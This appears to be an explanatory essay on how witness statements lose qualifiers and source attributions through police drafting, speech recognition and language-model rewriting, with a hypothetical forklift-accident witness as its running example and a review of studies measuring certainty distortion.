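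Edits for length and style then remove most of the remaining qualifiers. Two uses of "approximately" in two lines look clumsy, so the editor cuts one and shortens the other to "about". "I heard no alarm" is shorter than "I do not recall an alarm", but it turns a gap in memory into a claim about what the supervisor perceived. The final version, which the supervisor is asked to sign, merges the sentences, drops the last "about" and makes the alarm sentence match the others.

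Software can combine several of these stages. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that drafts police reports from error-prone automatic transcripts for officers to check. Its developers report that 326 police agencies were piloting it. A tool that goes straight from transcript to draft may leave no summary to inspect, so a reviewer tracing a "maybe" has to compare the draft with the transcript or the audio.

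### Statements written by police officers

People also lose details when they write statements for others, so it is fairer to compare software with them than with perfection. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 recorded interviews of real witnesses and victims in England and Wales with the statements that officers wrote by hand and the interviewees signed. Most of the cases were thefts. A coder checked whether each detail from the interview appeared intact in the statement and counted the details that appeared only in the statement.

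All 15 statements contained errors, and 13 included details the witness had never mentioned. Of the roughly 3,570 details across the 15 cases, about 66% matched and officers omitted about 15%. In individual cases, the share that matched ranged from 19% to 87%, and the share officers omitted ranged from under 1% to 52%.

Some of the examples involve words about what the witness saw or heard, and each change makes the witness seem better placed to know what happened. One witness "couldn't hear what was being said", but the statement read "I recall the conversation during this". Another officer left out "I didn't actually see any damage", which is similar to the supervisor's remark about the alarm. One statement gained the sentence "There were no obstructions to my view", although the witness had said nothing like it.

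The study is small, and its interviews come from a 2001 evaluation of police interviewing. The coder sorted details into categories such as people, actions and objects but had none for qualifiers, so the figures don't measure how often officers leave out words like "maybe".

Walsh, Areh and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements*. Thirty mock witnesses each watched a crime video lasting about two and a half minutes. Within two hours, a professional investigator interviewed each witness and wrote the statement. On average, the statements matched 87% of what the witnesses had said, but the worst matched only 52%, and 29 of the 30 differed from the spoken account somewhere. More skilled interviewers wrote more accurate statements, but years of experience did not correlate with accuracy. The conditions were fairly favorable,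 since the investigators had taken a refresher course the week before and every interview took less than half an hour.

Much of the loss may happen during note-taking, before anyone drafts the statement. Milne and colleagues review an experiment in which 13 American investigators took notes on an interview with a mock witness. The notes omitted 68% of the information from the interview, but 94% of what they contained reached the investigators' reports accurately. Even supposedly verbatim notes of 20 interviews with children lacked a quarter of the relevant details.

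Omitting a qualifier changes the meaning of the sentence that remains. This differs from leaving out irrelevant details, which is acceptable because a statement is supposed to be selective.

Linguists have studied how the wording changes. Rock's *The genesis of a witness statement* followed one session from the witness's first telling to the officer's final text. Jonsson and Linell's *Story generations* (1991) compared police interrogations about fraud, theft and shoplifting with the written reports. Van Charldorp's *What happened?* (2014), a study of 11 interrogations, found that the written story was more factual, detailed, precise and intentional than the spoken one. That added precision is a risk for S2 and S3, which contain figures that the supervisor deliberately left imprecise.

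Komter, in *Practical narratives in the criminal law process*, describes how a suspect's statement acquires "a thick layer of legal varnish", partly because officers write with the file's later readers in mind. *On being heard in court trials and police interrogations*, a thesis on Swedish cases, reports that a considerable part of the information in written reports of suspects' stories came from the police. These findings may not fully apply to witnesses, because an officer has more reason to make a suspect's admission sound certain than a bystander's estimate of speed.

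All of this research concerns the police. Similar figures for solicitors would be useful, but legal privilege usually keeps their interview records away from researchers.

### Clean and verbatim transcripts

Later readers often treat a transcript as the interview itself. Haworth, a linguist, told a UK Parliament committee that criminal courts start from the police transcript of a suspect's interview, not the recording. *Understanding the role of transcription in evidential consistency of police interview records* found that police transcribers leave out much of the detail of how the people in the room interacted. Without that detail, a later reader can't tell how far the interviewer shaped the answer.

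Speech-recognition software can also omit some of what a speaker says. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, distinguish verbatim transcripts, which keep every "um", repetition and false start, from "intended" transcripts, which omit them. They argue that many recognisers were trained on a mixture of the two, so the same hesitation may be transcribed in one place and omitted in another.

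Researchers at a speech company tested how well OpenAI's recogniser Whisper and other systems capture hesitations, repetitions and similar features. Their score combines the share of real features a system finds with the share of its finds that are real. On English speech, unmodified Whisper scored 12% and two other systems scored about 86%. The researchers' own model scored highest, at 91%, but the gap between the existing systems is large even without it.

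None of the qualifiers in S2, S3 or S6 is filler, so a transcriber who followed the rules for clean transcripts would keep them all. But a clean transcript could still omit other evidence of doubt. Suppose the supervisor had said, "It was four, no, um, about ten past four." The clean version would be "It was about ten past four", and a reader would not know that the supervisor was working out the time while speaking.

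Speech recognisers still lose some hesitations when set to keep them. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, ran five recognisers with that setting on 22 recordings of non-native speakers telling a story. They kept between 41% and 99% of fillers and between 22.5% and 80% of repeated words. AssemblyAI kept the most fillers but the fewest repetitions, so a good result for one doesn't guarantee the other. Two systems also inserted fillers that the speakers hadn't used, which would make a confident witness look hesitant. The sample was small, with only 40 repetitions, and these products may have changed since.

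An overall accuracy figure won't reveal these problems. The usual measure, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and added words against a reference transcript. If the reference already omits hesitations, a system isn't penalized for deleting them. Wagner and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Whisper's measured error on one set of meeting recordings came from differences of style, not lost content. A firm choosing software for witness interviews should therefore ask what kind of reference the supplier used, and test the software on words like "maybe" and "about".

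Speech recognition software can mistranscribe the words that matter most to a case. Molloy (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, reports systematic errors on operationally important terms in police radio traffic from Baltimore and Chicago. Transcription should be more accurate for an interview in a quiet office, but it might not be for one recorded beside a loading bay.

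### Invented words and wrong speakers

Speech recognisers sometimes produce words that nobody spoke. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), human annotators listened to clips from company earnings calls and marked any transcribed words that had no basis in the audio. Between 21% and 44% of the clips contained such errors, depending on which of seven recognisers was used. Everyday rates should be much lower, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

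The most common invented words included "yeah", "okay" and "yes", which are answers in an interview. If the interviewer asks "Did the alarm sound?" and the supervisor thinks for several seconds before replying "I don't remember", a "yes" inserted into the pause would contradict S6. Pauses are a plausible place for such insertions, since *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper can generate text from recordings that contain no speech.

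Software must also work out who spoke when, which is called diarization. The usual error rate adds up the duration of missed speech, non-speech treated as speech, and speech assigned to the wrong speaker. Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, found rates of about 10% to 20% on recordings with two speakers.

Most of that error was missed speech, typically about a third of a second at the start or end of a longer stretch. "I think" takes about that long to say and often comes at the start of a sentence. If the software transcribes only the stretches it detects, "I think the driver was on his phone" could lose its first two words and still look like a complete sentence.

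Speaker labels are wrong much more often when people talk over each other. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on nearly 33 hours of difficult recordings, mostly in Chinese and English. The systems detected 71% to 93% of overlapping speech but credited only 31% to 63% to the right speaker. They also confused speakers with similar voices more often, even when nobody interrupted. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a total diarization error of 44.7% on audio from police body-worn cameras, including 7.7 percentage points from speech credited to the wrong speaker.

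A wrong speaker label can replace a qualified claim with an unqualified one, even if every word is transcribed correctly. Suppose the interviewer repeats S3 back as "So, ten past four", and the software attributes that line to the supervisor. The supervisor then appears to have given the time twice, once with a qualifier and once without, and a drafter aiming for a clean sentence will probably use the shorter version.

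### Why the first wording has evidential value

How sure a witness sounds at the first interview is evidence of whether they are right. The strongest support comes from research on line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick out the offender. John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) reviewed this research in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* and concluded that confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police run the line-up properly and record the witness's confidence at once. Witnesses who were highly confident at that first line-up were usually right, while those who expressed doubt made far more mistakes. Confidence expressed later, at trial, was a much poorer guide.

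A witness can become more confident without remembering anything new. In an experiment by Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998), people watched a video and then tried to identify the culprit from photographs that didn't include him. Everyone picked an innocent person. Those who were then told they had identified the suspect later remembered having been more certain when they chose, and having had a better view, than those who were told nothing. A lawyer therefore can't recover a lost "maybe" by asking the supervisor a year later how sure they were at the time. By then the supervisor may have talked to Dana, read the accident report and learned that the company accepts that the forklift was speeding.

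The accuracy figures for line-up choices may not apply to estimates of speed and time, but what other people say afterwards can influence the supervisor's memory in the same way. That is reason enough to keep the supervisor's original words and the date they were spoken.

The statement can be one of those influences, which is why, under Practice Direction 57AC, it should go through as few drafts as practicable. The risk continues after signing because, as Milne and colleagues point out, witnesses may reread their statements before they testify.

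*Law and (rec)order* sets out the case for taking a police officer's account before the officer watches body-worn camera footage. Watching first may make the account more accurate, but it also makes it hard to tell what the officer remembers from what the camera recorded. The same reasoning favours recording the supervisor's unaided account before anyone shows them the maintenance log or a draft.

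### How small losses add up

Even a drafting process that preserves nearly every qualifier at each step can be unreliable overall. Let *r* be the probability that one qualifier survives one step. If the steps are independent, it survives *k* steps with probability *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. If the qualifiers are also independent of each other, the probability that all *n* of them survive is

*P*(all survive) = (*r*<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup> = *r*<sup>*nk*</sup>

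The supervisor's account contains six qualifiers, from "maybe" to "I don't remember whether". Suppose each has a 95% chance of being kept at each of three rewriting steps (the summary, the first draft and the edit). Then *nk* is 18, and the chance that all six are kept is 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or about 0.40. So about 60% of such statements would lose at least one qualifier, although the average loss is less than one per statement.

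| Chance of surviving one step | One qualifier survives three steps | All six survive three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 15% |
| 95% | 86% | 40% |
| 99% | 97% | 83% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative. None of the studies of police statements measured *r* for qualifiers. The next section covers an experiment that is better suited to the formula, in which the same claims went through five rounds of paraphrasing. The chance also varies from one qualifier to another. An editor can delete "I'm not good with speeds" without touching the sentence around it, but removing "I don't remember whether" means making a claim about the alarm.

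The calculation also assumes that qualifiers are lost independently, which is probably false. An editor who dislikes hedging will cut "maybe", "about" and "I think" together. In the extreme case, each step either keeps all six qualifiers or deletes all six, and the chance of an intact statement rises to 86%. The other 14% would have no qualifiers left. The average loss is the same, but it is concentrated in fewer statements.

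The formula also doesn't account for repairs, though a reviewer who compares the draft with the transcript can put "maybe" back. Using fewer steps also helps. If the drafter skips the summary and writes the final wording directly from the transcript, the number of rewriting steps falls from three to one. If each qualifier has a 95% chance of surviving each step, the chance that all six survive then rises from 40% to 74%.

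## How language models change the strength of a claim when they rewrite it

The studies of police statements counted missing details but not missing qualifiers. Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty more directly, in language models. They gave models single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, asked for rewrites, and checked whether each rewrite sounded as certain as its source. Most of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. The experiment included no affidavits or interviews, so a law firm can't use its percentages to predict how often its own drafts will misstate certainty. But the results do show which instructions and settings make the problem better or worse.

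### What counts as a change in certainty

Suppose that every text *x* expresses some level of certainty *c*(*x*), from 0 to 1. The certainty difference between a source and its rewrite is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source (inflation), a negative δ means it sounds less certain (deflation), and zero means it sounds equally certain. For example, using invented scores, if "I think the driver was on his phone" scored 0.6 and "The driver was on his phone" scored 0.9, δ would be +0.3. Even if the driver was on his phone, the rewrite overstates how sure the supervisor was.

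Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero:

CD = (rewrites with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all rewrites)

This measure ignores the size of the change, so changing "may" to "probably does" counts as much as changing "may" to "does". It also adds together the share of rewrites that strengthen a claim and the share that weaken one.

No instrument directly measures *c*(*x*), how certain a text sounds. The researchers tried programs that score one text at a time, but these missed changes that any reader would notice. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence saying findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore estimated δ, the difference in certainty, by comparing the two texts side by side and asking which sounded more certain.

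### A model as the judge

They gave this comparison to another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which received the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to show which was which. It first listed the words in each text that related to certainty, then chose one of five answers ranging from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".

Models can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers asked about every pair twice, swapping the order. They kept the weaker answer if both pointed to the same text but differed in strength, and counted the pair as a tie if the answers pointed to different texts. Answers conflicted on roughly 7% to 13% of the scientific paraphrases and 10% to 18% of the news-style rewrites, depending on which model wrote them.

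To test whether people agreed with the model judge, the researchers recruited annotators online and kept the answers of 129 who passed their quality checks. Together, the annotators compared 240 pairs, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's α, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then measured how well each annotator's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. The typical annotator had a rank correlation of 0.34 with that consensus, and the model judge had 0.47.

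So the model judge predicts the average reader better than one randomly chosen person does, which is not a very demanding standard. The low agreement among annotators also matters, because a solicitor and a witness reading the same draft may honestly disagree about whether it has become firmer.

The model judge also reports differences that don't exist. In an earlier trial with three possible answers instead of five, the researchers tested it on pairs built to differ in certainty or to match. The judge identified 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported a difference in 13 and gave inconsistent answers on another 25. A distortion rate of 12% or 13% is therefore hard to distinguish from the judge's own errors, though errors at that level can't account for rates of 50% or more.

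### Results by task

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a New York Times journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language. The table shows the share of rewrites with any change in certainty.

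| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Rewriting in a news style distorted the strength of claims the most. Claude and Gemini adopted phrasing from science journalism, such as "Researchers have" and "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own "We find" and changed less. A lawyer who asks for a "compelling narrative" may be asking for a similar style.

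Models preserved the strength of claims better in the X-ray sentences than in the scientific ones. The researchers suggest this may be because each X-ray sentence describes a particular patient, whereas a model may have seen a general scientific claim many times in training, often in firmer words, and revert to that wording. But the instructions also differed. The prompt for scientific paraphrases told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, while the prompt for X-ray paraphrases did not. A model that avoids copying the word "may" has to replace it, and the replacement can be stronger or weaker.

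The 75% figure includes every shift the model judge could detect. When the researchers counted only the rewrites it rated "clearly" more or less certain than the source, the distortion rate for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Replacing the model judge with an older type of classifier also gave lower rates for the same five models, of about 29% to 42% for news and 3% to 13% for X-ray sentences. Distortion appeared under every measure, but its measured frequency depends heavily on what counts as a change.

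Some slight changes in wording would matter a good deal in a sworn statement. One source sentence reported that three in four participants "perceived" advertisements to breach an industry code, and Claude's paraphrase said that they "identified" the advertisements as violating it. The paraphrase comes close to stating that the advertisements did breach the code, which the source left open. A similar edit to S5 would say that the supervisor "noticed" the driver was on his phone.

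### More inflation than deflation

Most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. On scientific sentences, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it, while Llama deflated it more often.

Most of the models strengthened uncertain sentences more often than they weakened certain ones. Heavily qualified sentences have room to become firmer, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since very firm sentences have just as much room to become weaker. The researchers ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences, while models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. In the X-ray reports, the corresponding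 figures were 25% to 30% and under 16%, with Llama again an exception.

A statement may contain 40 plain facts and five qualified ones, and a model is most likely to strengthen the qualified ones. Averaging the change in strength over the whole document will therefore understate the risk to the sentences that most need protecting.

Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific sentences that were already firm. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves." A model could similarly change "I saw the forklift" in S1 to "I clearly saw the forklift," and the other side's lawyer could then ask about the word "clearly."

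Weakening a claim also does harm. One rewrite changed a finding that the source called "shown" to something "the results suggest". If the supervisor saw the forklift come round the end of the aisle, but the draft says it "appeared to come round the end of the aisle", the supervisor loses firm first-hand evidence and may look evasive.

Shortening is part of the explanation, since a model asked for brevity can drop a qualifier and keep the main claim. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But even among rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models inflated the certainty of about half of the news-style sentences. A rule against shortening would not have prevented the change from "perceived" to "identified", because each is one word.

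### Five paraphrases in a row

The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times, and compared every version with the original sentence. With scientific sentences, nearly all the changes in claim strength happened in the first paraphrase. With X-ray sentences, the share of strengthened claims kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of weakened claims stayed roughly flat, so later rounds mostly made claims stronger.

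The qualifiers disappeared gradually. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might accept every step, since "may be" is a fair paraphrase of "could be".

These results offer a rough test of the survival formula in the previous section. If each paraphrase carried an independent 20% risk of inflation, then 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, of the sentences would be inflated after five rounds. The observed figure was 40%. Many of the sentences were already firm and had few qualifiers to remove. Some qualifiers are also probably easier to drop than others, so they disappear early and those that remain are more likely to survive. The formula therefore overestimates inflation when a single model repeatedly paraphrases its own text. It may be more accurate for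 a chain in which a transcription tool, a model and two lawyers each change the text in different ways, but the experiment did not test such a chain.

X-ray reports express a lot of uncertainty, which may be why the losses kept growing. The researchers counted 4.84 uncertainty words per 100 in their medical sentences, compared with 1.54 in the scientific ones. The supervisor's account has six qualifiers in 70 words, or nearly nine per 100. That count includes whole phrases, so it isn't strictly comparable, but a candid witness's account evidently contains many qualifiers that a model could remove.

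### Larger models, steadier settings and longer texts

Larger models distorted claims less often in some cases. On news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. Across the GPT-5.4 family, the rate was similar for the smallest model (44.3%) and the largest (46.1%), although the direction of the distortion changed. The largest GPT model strengthened the claim in 15.1% of the news rewrites and weakened it in 31%. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus was hardly better than Haiku (27.4% against 29.1%), and the middle-sized GPT model had the lowest rate, 11.1%. The tests ran between March and May 2026, so they don't directly measure models released since.

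Setting the temperature to 0 made distortion worse in these tests, by 9% to 20% depending on the model, and most of the extra changes were inflations. A careful user might choose this setting for legal work because it makes results more repeatable. At 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next word, while ordinary settings pick partly at random among the likelier words. If the most likely wording is a confident one, greedy decoding removes the cases where random choice would have kept "may".

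Certainty changed less often in longer texts. The researchers had models rewrite 500 academic abstracts and the findings from 800 X-ray reports, then matched the original and rewritten claims and compared their certainty. It changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from the abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences from the X-ray reports. In the abstracts, claims became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. The researchers did not check this version of the model judge against human readers, and they call the results initial evidence.

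A statement with 50 factual claims would contain between one and three altered claims at the medical rates, and about 8 to 12 at the rates for abstracts.

### Telling the model to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy, asking the model to preserve the original certainty, reduces distortion but does not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific prompts, one at a time: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three in place, the average share of rewrites that changed the strength of the claim fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

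The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation in similar proportion. Adding the third made the two about equally common, or made deflation more common. In the paraphrases, inflation fell from 26.7% to 19.4% over the three instructions, while deflation, calculated by subtraction, fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

Errors that cancel out on average may suit someone studying thousands of news items, but they don't help a witness. Suppose a model turns "I think the driver was on his phone" into "The driver was on his phone" and turns "I saw the forklift" into "I believe I saw the forklift". If the two changes are equal in size, the average δ is zero even though the distortion rate is 100%. The supervisor now has one sentence that claims too much and another that claims too little. Each fact in a statement may be disputed separately, so understating the claim about the forklift doesn't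 make up for overstating the one about the phone.

The researchers think better results may require comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change the strength of a claim, as part of checking the draft.

### Evidence from essays and science summaries

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models change more than people ask them to. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three models. They converted each essay into a set of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding) and measured how far revision moved it. The models moved the essays much further than the students had, and in a common direction, even when told to make minimal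 edits or correct only the grammar.

In one example, a student hedged as a witness might, writing that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Neither change corrected a grammatical error.

The models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% under the minimal-edit instruction. In testimony, such cuts could remove phrases like "I saw" and "Dana told me."

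Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much the meaning of essays changed, not how certain they sounded, and an essay's meaning can change a lot without its claims becoming firmer. In a separate experiment with 100 people, essays written with heavy use of a model were more likely to stay neutral on the question, which is closer to weakening a claim than strengthening it. The heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written unaided. That is discouraging for anyone who relies on the declarant to object to a smooth draft.

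Summaries of scientific research show a related fault, in which claims can become too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries changed a specific group to people in general, the past tense to the present, or a finding to a recommendation. In one case, a trial had found that two weekly doses of a drug improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in certain young patients. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The same fault in a witness statement would change "The alarm light was off that afternoon" to "The alarm light does not work".

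The three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt. Claude models stayed close to the originals, which contrasts with Claude Haiku's 74.8% in the news test. However, the two tests used different model versions and tasks and measured different faults. A model that preserves the scope of a claim may still change its certainty.

Belem and colleagues found 23.9% distortion in real news reports of the same scientific findings, well below the models' 44% to 75%, but the journalists had worked under different conditions and from fuller information. Peters and Chin-Yee made a better comparison, between model and expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with hurried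 press officers or paralegals.

The studies differ on two practical points, temperature and prompt wording. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that it made certainty distortion worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. With that instruction, overgeneralisation rose from 45% to 60% for ChatGPT-4o but fell from 11% to 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so "be accurate" seems to be a poor instruction for some models. Asking for a named property, such as the degree of certainty, worked better in the later study, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same texts. A firm should test its drafting tool with the exact prompt and settings it intends to use.

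### Why models inflate certainty

Genre is one plausible cause. Science journalism favours confident language, while radiologists have conventions for grading doubt, and a model trained on both may follow the habits of whichever genre it is asked to write. This fits the jump in distortion when Claude and Gemini wrote as journalists. Genre can't be the only cause, because the models also distorted claims in plain paraphrases, and their news versions did so more often than the journalists' own. If genre does matter, the word "affidavit" in a prompt could lead a model to imitate published affidavits, which are full of unqualified first-person assertions. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

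Training on human preferences is another possible cause. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the kind those people prefer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced overconfident answers largely to this stage and found that the raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. When asked to signal how sure they were, the models, which dated from 2023, used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

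The same study helps explain why deleting a qualifier has such a large effect. In a trivia game, participants chose whether to rely on a computer's answer after seeing only how it began. Nearly 90% relied on answers that opened with a phrase of certainty, and nearly 90% relied on plain statements. When the answer opened with doubt, about 90% preferred to look it up. Only 25 people took part in that setting, and a judge reads evidence more sceptically than a trivia player reads an answer. Still, the result suggests that leaving out "I think" is enough to make a draft sound certain, even if it doesn't add "certainly".

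Zhou and colleagues studied models answering questions, but a model that has learned to answer decisively may also rewrite decisively. Both Abdulhai and colleagues and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest preference training as a cause of what they saw. None of these studies tested how preference training affects rewriting. Researchers could test this directly by having the same model rewrite the same sentences before and after that training and comparing the results.

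A third idea is that a model strengthens claims when its confidence in them is high and weakens them when it is low. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models how strongly they supported each scientific claim, then comparing the answers with the direction and size of the distortion. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1), which counts against the idea, though a model's self-reported confidence is an unreliable measure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence from how consistently it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and found that the confidence behind a phrase such as "I think" varied between kinds of task.

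If the result on belief holds up, it is mildly good news for witnesses, because how plausible a model rates the claim that forklift drivers use their phones would have little influence on S5. It would also mean that a drafter can't use the model's plausibility ratings to predict which claims will change in strength.

Preference training seems to me the most likely general cause of these changes in claim strength, and genre the most likely reason they differ between tasks, but the evidence for both is indirect.

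### How far the figures apply to affidavits

Belem and colleagues list legal text among the areas they have yet to test, and the other experiments described here didn't use testimony either. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), an analysis of language models in policing, warns that several officers' statements could be nearly identical and suggest collusion, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

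The X-ray results are probably the closest match to the supervisor's account. Like a radiologist's findings, the account describes a particular event that can't have been in the model's training data, and it mixes firm observations with heavily qualified ones. The scientific paraphrases were written under a ban on copying, whereas a drafting tool could be instructed to keep the witness's own words. Both points suggest that a well-instructed tool could do better than the 37.5% to 64% found for those paraphrases.

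Other differences suggest that a model may inflate certainty more when drafting a sworn statement than when rewriting a radiologist's sentence. The radiologist's sentence is already written prose, whereas an interview is speech, with repetitions and half-finished thoughts, so turning it into a statement takes heavier rewriting. Drafting usually also involves selecting and shortening material, and shortening is one cause of inflated certainty. The draft may then go back to the model for several rounds of edits.

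δ does not capture changes to some of the supervisor's qualifiers. Its definition assumes that the source and the rewrite make the same claim. S6 makes no claim about the alarm, so a draft that says "The alarm did not sound" has no earlier level of certainty to compare with. If a draft drops Dana from S4, a certainty score may not register the loss, since the sentence may sound no firmer without her. Confusion of sources needs its own tests. *FACTWASH* (2026), which deals with rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, is one attempt.

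For these reasons, I would apply the direction of these errors to affidavits, but not the percentages. I expect a general-purpose model to change the strength of some claims, and to make qualified claims firmer more often than weaker. I also expect that an instruction in the prompt will reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Nobody yet knows whether the error rate for affidavits is 5% or 50%.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) is a medical benchmark that tests whether language models preserve uncertainty when they summarize clinical texts or rewrite them in plain language. It pairs each expression of uncertainty with the finding it qualifies and checks whether the finding appears in the model's version. Among the findings that do, it counts how many keep the same level of uncertainty and how many become definite assertions. This separates omitting a claim, which a drafter may do for good reason,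 from keeping the claim and removing the doubt. A version for testimony would use interview transcripts instead of clinical notes and report results separately for phrases about memory, estimates and inferences. It would also have to count claims that appear in the draft but not in the transcript.

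## How language models blur what a person saw, heard from others and believes

A draft can keep each claim as certain as the declarant made it and still misstate how the declarant knows it. For example, "The brakes had been reported the week before" sounds no more certain than S4, because the supervisor expressed no doubt. But it leaves out Dana, so a court will assume that the supervisor knew about the report first-hand.

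### Five source errors

The faulty drafts in this table and the remark about a maintenance log are invented. The remark adds a document to the supervisor's account.

| Error | What the supervisor said | Faulty draft | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting phrase disappears | S4 | "The brakes had been reported the week before." | The supervisor knew of the report first-hand |
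| The draft credits the wrong speaker | S4 | "The driver told me afterwards that the brakes had been reported the week before." | The driver may have known about the fault and driven anyway |
| An inference becomes an observation | S5 | "I saw the driver using his phone." | The supervisor saw a phone |
| A document becomes a memory | "The log shows a brake report on 3 March." | "I remember a brake report on 3 March." | A witness independently confirms the log |
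| First-person narration covers everything | S1 and S4 | "I saw the forklift come round the end of the aisle. Its brakes had been reported the week before." | The supervisor witnessed both |

Summarising makes each of these errors more likely. "Dana told me afterwards that" takes up five of the thirteen words in S4, and deleting it leaves a complete sentence about the forklift. A summariser looking for facts about the accident can easily treat those five words as unnecessary, but they contain the main clause. The supervisor asserted that Dana said something about the forklift, and deleting the words turns this into the supervisor's own claim about the forklift.

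Summaries also tend to group material by topic. If the interview covered Dana's remark, a complaint by the driver and an entry in the log, a summary might put all three under "Brakes". Whoever writes the draft then has to match each claim to its source again, and may get one wrong. A model given the log and the transcript together can make a similar mistake, because it receives both as one long run of text. It can take a date from the log to complete a sentence about what the supervisor remembers.

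In S5, the witness says, "I think the driver was on his phone, because he was looking down." A summary can shorten this to "driver on phone" without looking careless, but it then omits both "I think" and what the witness actually saw. Because the summary is of an eyewitness's account, the next drafter may understandably assume that the witness saw the driver using the phone.

The first-person form then changes how readers interpret what remains. "The brakes had been reported" leaves open who knew when it appears in a lawyer's memo, but in a statement the supervisor signs, readers attribute that knowledge to the supervisor unless something indicates otherwise.

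Human drafters make these mistakes too, as the police statements that Milne and colleagues examined show.

### Testing whether models separate belief from fact

To keep sources apart, a model needs at least to distinguish "X is true" from "this person believes X". Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a benchmark called KaBLE that tests this ability. It has 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, built from statements that are clearly true or clearly false. Three kinds of question are relevant here:

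- **Checking a fact.** The model has to say whether a statement is true.
- **Confirming a first-person belief.** "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?"
- **Confirming a third-person belief.** "Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X?"

The answer to both belief questions is yes, whether or not X is true. A reader could answer them without knowing anything about X.

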